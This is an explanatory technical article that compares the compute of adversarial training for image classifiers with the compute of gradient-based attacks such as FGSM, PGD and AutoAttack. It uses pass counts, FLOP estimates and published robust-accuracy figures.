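# The compute cost of adversarial training compared with the cost of gradient attacks

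## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how their costs are counted

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. At every training step, the developer attacks the current network to produce inputs that make it fail, then trains it to answer those inputs correctly. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where it held up longer than most rival defences. The attacks add a lot of computation to ordinary training. An attacker with a copy of the finished network needs much less computation, often just a few passes through the network for each input. Comparing the two amounts requires definitions of the attack and the defence, and a common unit of computation.

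### The attacker and the limit on the attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) shifted a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the result, in which the classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

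*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, given a distance measure d and a perturbation budget ε. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a class other than c, d(x, z) ≤ ε, and z is a valid image. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), and a common budget is 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by at most 8.

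Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change pushes the sum the same way, and the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 can shift the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

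A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, whereas in a black-box attack the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The costs compared here are for white-box attacks.

Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that such attackers are realistic. They argue that anyone who can read a system's weights and alter its image stream might as well change the prediction directly. That seems right for a classifier kept on one company's servers, but less so where a developer has published the weights. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, so an attacker can compute them on a substitute, though they become less effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that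 a defended CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy when attacked using its own gradients and 64.2% when the gradients came from an independently trained copy.

### Two gradient attacks

The loss, L(θ, x, y), is large when a network with weights θ gives a bad answer on input x with correct label y. To train the network, the trainer computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it.

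The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full budget, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. Real networks are nonlinear, so FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, but it still gave one undefended network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25.

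Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π enforces the budget by resetting any pixel value more than ε away from the original to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and PGD-K means PGD with K steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD-7 with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8. Four such steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, which leaves three to adjust the perturbation.

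Nobody can check exhaustively how close PGD comes to the worst input within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that this was too optimistic about PGD as people run it. A fixed step size can stall the search. A network with very confident outputs can also have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and such a network looks robust only because the attack has failed.

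Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

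Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such figures comparable. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses, the third (FAB) is a different white-box attack, and the fourth (Square Attack) needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble and a variant that uses slightly more compute on more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images per model.

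### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem and the defender's as a single objective:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the change δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. If the defender could drive this worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation in S would fool the network, whatever the attack method, but perturbations outside S still might.

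The developer runs PGD-K on a batch of training images against the current weights, then performs an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem's conditions do not hold here, because neural networks' functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when they trained this way.

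The developer has to run the attack again for every batch until training ends, because adversarial examples exploit the network's current weaknesses and each training step changes the network. Examples computed once and stored would become outdated. These repeated attacks are the main reason adversarial training takes so much compute.

The extra compute for adversarial training gives the defender a network that resists some attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The ordinarily trained network had 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% against PGD-20, while the network trained against PGD-7 had 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% against PGD-20. A popular variant, TRADES, changes the loss so that the developer can choose the balance between clean accuracy and stability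 under attack.

### Counting passes

Adversarial training and gradient attacks both use their compute for forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the network on an input, and a backward pass works back through the network from the loss towards the input to compute gradients. Compute is conveniently measured in units of one forward pass.

A backward pass takes as much compute as one or two forward passes, depending on which gradients it produces. In a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication. The backward pass uses δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying δ by X gives the gradient for the weights, which the trainer needs to update W. Multiplying W by δ gives the gradient for the layer's input, which is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. For a layer with a inputs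 and b outputs and a batch of n examples, each of these three multiplications takes 2abn operations, according to an analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla for the research organisation Epoch AI.

Training computes gradients with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs, so its backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. An attacker doesn't update the weights and can skip their gradients, so the attack's backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

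| Operation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 |
| Backward pass for the input gradient alone | about 1 |
| Backward pass that also yields weight gradients | about 2 |
| One attack step (FGSM, or one step of PGD) | 2 |
| A PGD-K attack | 2K |
| One ordinary training step | 3 |

These figures are approximate. Hobbhahn and Sevilla found that the ratio of backward to forward compute in training can range from 1:1 to 3:1. Very shallow networks are near the bottom of that range, because training doesn't need the gradient for the image and the first layer can skip that product. Small batches can raise the ratio, because updating the weights then takes a noticeable share of the compute. The ratio stays close to 2:1 for deep networks with large batches. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use the same figures, 3 for an ordinary step and 2 for an attack step, to calculate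 the compute for their own training runs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Shafahi and colleagues instead treat the input gradient and the weight gradient as requiring equal compute, so they count an attack step as equal to a training step and PGD-K training as K + 1 times the compute of ordinary training. This overstates the compute for an attack step by half if the software skips the weight gradients, and is about right if it computes and discards them.

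The amount of compute in a pass depends on the size of the network and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass through WideResNet-28-10, a mid-sized image classifier with 36 million parameters, and 77.6 billion for the larger WideResNet-70-16. On the larger network, each image therefore takes about 155 billion FLOPs per attack step and about 233 billion per ordinary training step. For language models, the usual approximation for a forward pass is 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so processing 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 trillion FLOPs.

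Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, defend FLOPs as the measure of an attacker's effort. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't depend heavily on the hardware or on how well the code is tuned, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy or dollars. The measure leaves out the human labour of devising an attack, which can be considerable when the defence is new.

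### What a cipher's user gets for the money

Security engineers have long judged a system by its work factor, the least effort an attacker must spend to break it. Encryption, for example, has a work factor that favours the defender. Ehghaghi and colleagues complain that safety tests of language models usually report how often an attack succeeds but not the resources it took.

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and if the cipher has no flaw, an attacker can only try keys until one works. Adding one bit to the key doubles the number of possible keys. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that an attacker with custom chips could recover a 40-bit key for about a tenth of a cent and a 56-bit key for $38. The 16 extra bits made the attack tens of thousands of times more expensive. Yet encrypting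 with even a 128-bit key takes the user little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

Modern ciphers keep this property. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), from the US standards agency, allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. According to CryptoHives' *NIST FIPS 197*, a software library's summary of the standard, the cipher scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with the shortest key and 14 with the longest. Moving from the shortest key to the longest therefore means 40% more rounds for the user, but it multiplies the number of keys to search by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. This assumes that no shortcut exists, and Blaze and colleagues warn that cryptographers consider that assumption rash.

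Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker, who has only gradients to work with, to the attacker in modern cryptography, who can solve only problems that take a feasible (polynomial) amount of time. The parallel is loose. Cryptography relies on a gap between the computation needed to use a scheme and the computation needed to break it, and the user can widen that gap with little extra computation. Restricting an attacker to gradients limits the kind of information the attack uses, and gradients take little computation to obtain.

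Adversarial training takes much more compute than an attack on a single image. The defender attacks every training image on every pass through the data, so training takes several times the usual compute. The attacker only has to attack the image that matters. Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, but it doesn't increase the compute needed for each attack step, because it changes the values of the weights without changing the number of multiplications. A step takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, whether the network is robust or a fragile one of the same design. An attacker who fails has therefore used little compute. However, the defender trains the network once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every new input.

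## What adversarial training adds to the cost of training

Adversarial training increases the compute needed for each training iteration, and a developer who wants a highly robust network usually also trains a larger network for more iterations. The increase per iteration can be calculated by counting passes through the network, and for the usual attacks it is a factor of between 2 and 30. The compute added by longer schedules, extra data and bigger networks is harder to estimate because it depends on how much robustness the developer wants. For the most robust image classifiers, these changes now add far more compute than the attacks do.

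### One iteration, pass by pass

Suppose a developer trains against PGD-7. Each of the attack's 7 steps takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, so the attack takes 14 forward passes' worth per image. The training step on the adversarial images takes another 3, for a total of 17 per iteration. An ordinary iteration has only the training step, so the training multiplier is 17/3, or about 5.7.

For K attack steps, the multiplier is

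(2K + 3)/3 = 1 + 2K/3

This gives 7.7 for K = 10 and 21 for K = 30. Training with a single step would lower the figure to 1.7, but robustness could collapse.

The K + 1 rule that Shafahi and colleagues use gives higher figures of 8 for K = 7, 11 for K = 10 and 31 for K = 30. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still counts this way, listing 1 forward and 1 backward pass for ordinary training, 3 of each for PGD-2 and 11 of each for PGD-10. These counts are right, but ten of the eleven backward passes in PGD-10 training can skip the weight gradients. If the developer's software does skip them, the K + 1 rule overstates the compute of the whole run, by almost half when K is large.

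The attack steps have to run one after another. As Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, each step needs the perturbation that the previous one produced. Extra GPUs can split up the images in a batch, but they can't run the steps for an image in parallel. Each step can reuse the previous step's memory, so adversarial training mainly increases training time. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper-Medium, a speech-recognition model, raised peak memory from 17.2 to 18.9 gigabytes and the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) from 0.42 to 2.91 hours.

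### The count for TRADES

TRADES needs more passes than plain PGD training, because its loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked version of each image. Bartoldson and colleagues count the passes for 10 attack steps:

| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean image, to get the output that the attack tries to move away from | 1 |
| 10 attack steps | 20 |
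| Clean and attacked image, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Full backward pass for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Ordinary training takes 3, so the multiplier is 9, compared with 7.7 for plain PGD-10. Bartoldson and colleagues also ran an automatic operation counter on their code and got the same 27. The code computes the clean output twice, and computing it once would reduce the total to 26.

They calculate from this that a whole training run takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images shown. Ordinary training of a language model takes 6 × N × D, with D in tokens. Most of the difference comes from the type of network rather than the attacks. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter for each image, whereas a language model needs 2 per parameter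 for each token. Multiplying 290 by the 27 passes gives roughly 7,800.

### Measured training times

Shafahi and colleagues timed three training runs of the same network on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, training against PGD-2 took 2,053 and training against PGD-7 took 5,157. Adversarial training therefore took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training with PGD-2 and 6.4 times as long with PGD-7. These ratios are a little above those from the corrected formula (2.3 and 5.7) and well below K + 1 (3 and 8).

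In these runs, going from two attack steps to seven added 3,104 minutes, or about 621 minutes per step. Subtracting two steps from the PGD-2 time leaves 811 minutes, the same as ordinary training. Training time is thus linear in K, as in both formulas, which differ only in slope. An attack step is equivalent to 100% of an ordinary iteration under the K + 1 rule and 67% by the count of operations. In these runs it took 77% of the time of an ordinary iteration. On CIFAR-10 it took 85%, and PGD-7 training took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times the 780 minutes for ordinary training.

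Newer measurements fall below both formulas' estimates. Johnson and Rim trained a small network on MNIST and found that an epoch took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each attack step took 49% as long as an ordinary iteration. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower ratios on two of the three image datasets used to train an 18-layer network against PGD-10.

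| Training data | K | K + 1 | (2K + 3)/3 | Measured slowdown | One step as a share of an ordinary iteration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 77% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 77% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 85% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| MNIST | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 50% | Johnson and Rim |
| MNIST | 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 | 49% | Johnson and Rim |
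| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 48% | Asante and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 35% | Asante and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 26% | Asante and colleagues |

The likely reason is that an ordinary iteration includes work that the attack steps don't repeat. The computer loads the images, randomly crops and flips them, and updates the weights once per iteration, however many attack steps there are. With a small network on a fast GPU, this work can take longer than the passes. On Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 small pictures in 200 classes), ordinary training took 64.7 minutes and each attack step added 16.6 minutes. If 16.6 minutes covers 2 forward passes, the 3 in ordinary training should take about 25 minutes, which leaves about 40 minutes for the other work.

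The figures from Asante and colleagues need some care, though. Ordinary training took 3.25 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 8.07 minutes on CIFAR-100, but a given network should take about equally long on both because they contain the same number of images of the same size. Something besides the passes must have differed between the runs.

A low measured slowdown means that the GPU was idle for part of ordinary training, not that the attacks need fewer operations. The measured time matters to a developer who rents GPUs by the hour, but the operation count is the better guide for large networks, where the forward and backward passes take up nearly all of the time. The operation count is also the figure to compare with an attacker's compute.

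### More data, longer schedules and larger networks

The training multiplier compares two runs with the same network and the same data. Developers who want high robustness change both.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks benefit from many more. Developers therefore make synthetic images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps. For their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on 5 million to 100 million images, equivalent to 100 to 2,000 epochs of ordinary CIFAR-10 training. They trained their most robust network on 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 epochs. About 300 million of these images were distinct.

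That network was also very large. It was a WideResNet-94-16, and the previous record-holder was a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Going by the sizes of its shallower relatives, the new one has about 365 million, ten times as many as the mid-sized WideResNet-28-10. The increases multiply, as a comparison with an ordinary 100-epoch run on the mid-sized network shows:

| | Ordinary run | Record adversarial run | Ratio |
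|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes' worth of compute per image | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Images shown | 5 million | 500 million | 100 |
| FLOPs per forward pass | 10.5 billion | about 106 billion | 10 |
| Total FLOPs | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | about 9,000 |

The total for the record run is an estimate, but it agrees with the "over 10²¹" that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They assume that an H100-class GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, one GPU would take about six minutes for the ordinary run and about 39 days for the record run, though real runs are slower. For comparison, their formula gives 4 × 10²² FLOPs for training the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama on a trillion tokens. Training the record classifier, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took about a thirtieth of that.

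It is debatable how much of the 9,000-fold increase in compute should be attributed to robustness. For a developer who would have trained the large network on 500 million images anyway, adversarial training multiplies the compute by only 9. But nobody needs to train at that scale on CIFAR-10 for clean accuracy, which ordinary training already brings close to 100%. The extra data and parameters are there for robustness, so it seems fair to count them. Treating the record as typical would be less fair, because a developer satisfied with the robustness of earlier networks needs much less compute.

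The FLOP totals above cover only training, not the compute needed to generate the synthetic images. The diffusion models behind the record run took 18 to 20 steps per image, so generating 300 million images took at least 5 billion runs of a generator network. Training the classifier took the equivalent of 13.5 billion forward passes. A developer can reuse the images for other networks.

Trial and error also adds compute, and the training multiplier applies to every trial run. Bartoldson and colleagues had to train preliminary networks to find suitable batch sizes and learning rates, and the best learning rate changed with the amount of data. Their whole study took 238 training runs and over 10²² FLOPs, at least seven times as much as the record run. Most of those runs were for measuring how robustness scales, so a developer who only wanted one good network would need fewer.

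Defending against several kinds of perturbation takes even more compute. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains up to three copies of a network side by side and periodically averages their weights. One copy learns from clean images, one from attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and one from attacks that limit the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 distance). With 10-step attacks, the three copies use as much compute per image as 3, 23 and 23 forward passes. The total of 49 is about 16 times the compute of ordinary training, although the finished network is no larger than usual.

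### From GPU clusters to single machines

These multipliers first became prohibitive on ImageNet, a standard dataset with about 1.28 million training photographs. At the usual resolution, each photograph contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs had been able to train adversarially on such data. One group used 53 Nvidia P100 GPUs in 2018, and another used 128 newer V100s in 2019. Even on CIFAR-10, PGD-7 training took about four days on a single Titan X GPU.

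Small adversarial training runs have since become quick. Asante and colleagues completed PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 in 19 minutes on one L40S, a current data-centre GPU. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement from hardware, because their network was smaller and less robust than the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. It kept 36.1% accuracy against PGD-50, while the 2017 network kept 45.8% against PGD-20. Faster GPUs also don't change the multiplier in operations, because they speed up ordinary training as well.

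For their ImageNet runs, Wang and colleagues cut the attack from 10 steps to 3 to save compute, which reduced an adversarial iteration from 23 forward passes to 9. They also doubled the number of epochs so that training would converge. This used up most of the saving, because two epochs with 3 steps take 18 forward passes per image, compared with 23 for one epoch with 10 steps.

Another way to reduce compute is to start from a pretrained network. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions, for two epochs on ImageNet with 10-step attacks. CLIP's smaller image network (ViT-B/16) took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. The larger one (ViT-L/14) took about 6 days on four, or 576 GPU-hours. The larger network needs only about five times as much compute per image, so its size explains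 little of the 58-fold difference, and neither figure is a safe basis for estimating the compute needed for a still larger model.

Fine-tuning adds little compute mainly because it needs so few epochs. At 7.7 times the normal compute, two epochs on ImageNet take about as much as ordinary training on 20 million images. OpenAI originally trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so the adversarial stage adds roughly 5% of the compute of a single pass through that data. The resulting robustness is modest. Across 16 datasets not used for its fine-tuning, the smaller network averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images and 25.8% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

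Adversarial training can also use more attack steps and fewer epochs, or the reverse. TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, originally used 2-step attacks for 10 epochs, which takes the compute of 70 forward passes per training image. A later group switched to stronger 10-step attacks for 2 epochs, which takes only 46, and also changed the optimiser. Waseda and colleagues found that the newer settings consistently gave better results.

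For the smaller network, Waseda and colleagues used much more compute to caption the images than for adversarial training. Their method guides its attacks with a written description of each image. A captioning model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 days on two A100s, or 480 GPU-hours, to describe all of ImageNet, while fine-tuning the network took 10 GPU-hours. A captioning model with 3 billion parameters described the dataset in 72 GPU-hours, and the network trained on its captions was about equally robust.

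## What a gradient attack costs per input

An attacker with a copy of the trained network can attack an image using the compute of 2 to a few hundred forward passes. Researchers testing a defence use far more, often thousands of passes per image, because they have to show that attacks fail. Adversarial training barely changes the compute needed for each attempt, but it makes attacks succeed on far fewer images.

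### From passes to FLOPs

One attack step takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, so FGSM takes 2 and PGD-20 takes 40. An attacker who restarts PGD from several random points multiplies this by the number of restarts. On a WideResNet-70-16, where a forward pass takes 77.6 billion FLOPs, the totals are:

| Attack on one image | Cost in forward passes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.16 trillion |
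| PGD-7 | 14 | 1.1 trillion |
| PGD-20 | 40 | 3.1 trillion |
| PGD-100 | 200 | 15.5 trillion |
| PGD-20 with 10 restarts | 400 | 31 trillion |

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* counts every backward pass as two forward passes, even though an attacker can skip the weight gradients. Counting this way would raise PGD-20 to the equivalent of 60 forward passes, or 4.7 trillion FLOPs.

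*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports attack times for a WideResNet-70-16 on one H100 GPU. A 100-step attack on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set took about 1,370 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per image. At that rate, 20 steps would take about 0.03 seconds per image. Even if the GPU cost $10 an hour, a PGD-20 attack on one image would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

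These totals are upper limits for a successful attack. Each step starts with a forward pass, which also shows whether the network already misclassifies the current image. The attacker can therefore check for success with almost no extra computation, stop as soon as the attack succeeds, and restart only if the previous run failed.

### Why testing a defence takes more

One successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one might have worked. To report robust accuracy, evaluators have to keep attacking the images that survive, which uses most of the compute.

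An image that survives all four attacks in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack takes at least 8,800 passes. The first attack runs for 100 steps, which takes 200 passes. The second makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class, for another 1,800. The third, FAB, also makes nine runs of 100 steps and needs at least as many passes as the second. The last, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 forward passes. An image that falls to the first attack skips the rest.

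*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how many queries AutoAttack uses on 30 robust networks, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. With the usual limits on how much each pixel can change, the average was about 190 queries per image on networks that lost all their accuracy, and 6,691 on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 67.8%. The highest average was 7,566, with a limit on the overall size of the change instead. The averages are close to 190 queries plus 96 for every percentage point of robust accuracy. This implies that an image that survives the attack takes roughly 9,800 queries, about 245 times as many as a PGD-20 attack, which would be some 760 trillion FLOPs on a WideResNet-70-16.

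Scionis and colleagues also built their own ensembles, with fixed budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the result most per extra query. The ensembles use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. One set of runs therefore gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack has to be rerun for each one.

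Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries made little difference under the per-pixel limits. The network that kept 67.8% robust accuracy against AutoAttack kept the same percentage at all three budgets, and the extra 8,000 queries did not lower robust accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points on any of the 30 networks. Croce and Hein give an example with an even larger difference in compute. One defence's developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, or 72,000 passes per image, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack.

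Since extra steps add so little, recent work has tried to get the same result with fewer steps. Part of the problem is that PGD maximises the loss. This lowers the probability of the correct class, but the attack succeeds only if another class overtakes it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one image. The version with the higher loss failed because the correct class still led by 30% to 20%, while the version with the lower loss succeeded, with a wrong class ahead by 57% to 35%. Their attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then optimises the gap between that probability and a wrong class's. They report that it is stronger and more cost-effective than earlier gradient attacks.

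Al-Najjar and Jelasity make a similar change to APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. Their variant starts with the ordinary loss and then switches to one based on the gap between classes. These are their results for the WideResNet-70-16:

| 100-step attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, ordinary loss | 73.48% | 1,370 |
| APGD, gap-based loss | 71.61% | 1,374 |
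| Improved variant | 70.74% | 1,372 |
| APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 70.73% | 9,897 |

The improved variant comes within 0.01 points of the slower attack in about a seventh of the time. The variant saved less time in tests where the faster attacks had five restarts. On one network in those tests, it took 6,340 seconds to reach 65.89%, while the slower attack took 11,163 seconds to reach 65.82%.

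Other researchers run less of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, leaves out FAB and cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images often succeed early and that more steps add little on robust ones. This is reasonable for comparing networks under identical conditions, but it can make each network look slightly more robust than it is.

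These savings matter much more to evaluators than to attackers. In the table above, the stronger attack used seven times the compute of ordinary APGD to break another 2.75% of the images. An attacker who can choose among images would switch to an easier one.

### What adversarial training does to the attacker's bill

Shafahi and colleagues ran several attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD-7. Their results, together with the original ones and those of Croce and Hein, show how the network's accuracy changes as attacks use more compute. Without an attack, the network classifies about 87% of the images correctly.

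| Attack | Most passes per image | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD-7 | 14 | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD-20 | 40 | 45.84% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD-100 | 200 | 45.29% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD-20 with 10 restarts | 400 | 45.53% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | about 9,800 | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

The first 2 passes lower accuracy by 31 points, and going from 2 passes to 40 lowers it by another 10. After that, using five times as many steps lowers it by only about half a point more, and ten restarts lower it by even less. AutoAttack uses about 245 times the compute of PGD-20 and lowers accuracy by less than 2 points more, and part of that drop comes from trying different kinds of attack.

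The same figures give an estimate of the compute per successful attack. Against the undefended network, PGD-20 fooled the classifier on every image, so each success took at most 40 passes. The defended network classified 8,725 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and PGD-20 broke 4,141 of them. If the attacker runs all 20 steps on each of those 8,725, a success takes about 84 passes, or roughly double. PGD-100 broke only about 55 more images, so running it on the 4,584 that survived PGD-20 would take about 17,000 passes for each additional success.

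Adversarial training divides the test images into two groups. Images in the first group take almost as little compute to attack as before, while no known attack has succeeded on images in the second with any amount of compute tried so far. Nearly half of the test images moved into the second group, which is a gain for the defender. But an attacker free to pick the image needs only about twice as much compute as before, and an attacker who needs one particular image often finds out within a few dozen passes whether the attack can succeed. A longer cipher key, by contrast, leaves every message breakable in principle but multiplies the compute needed to break each one.

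The plateau also depends on the attacker keeping to the threat model. The network that kept 67.8% accuracy in the tests by Scionis and colleagues had been trained against changes limited per pixel. When they instead limited the sum of all the changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 11.3%. The attack averaged 1,324 queries per image, a fifth of what it had used under the per-pixel limit, because far fewer images survived to the later stages. Extra compute also helped slightly more here, with the ensembles lowering accuracy from 11.1% with 4,000 queries to 10.4% with 12,000. An attacker facing a robust image may therefore gain more by changing the kind of perturbation, or making it larger, than by running more steps.

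### When the attacker has no gradients

These figures apply only if the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them can compute gradients on a substitute network, and the attack takes the same few passes. The extra compute goes into getting a good substitute. Mądry and colleagues used an independently trained copy of the network, which needed a full adversarial training run, and its gradients were less effective than the network's own. If someone has published a similar network, the attacker can use it without training a substitute.

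An attacker can also work without gradients, by sending the target many slightly different images and learning from its outputs. Square Attack does this using the network's score for each class. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that 5,000 such queries left 53.10% accuracy, while a single 100-step gradient attack left 44.75% for the compute of 200 forward passes. Gradients thus make attacks on an adversarially trained network much more efficient. Square Attack can be the stronger attack when a defence works by making gradients useless. On one such network in the same study, the gradient attack left 39.99% accuracy and Square Attack left 20.44%.

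An attacker who sees only the final label needs even more queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably on large datasets such as ImageNet, and that later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The forward passes run on the target's servers, so the attacker spends almost nothing on compute but has to pay fees, obtain accounts and risk detection.

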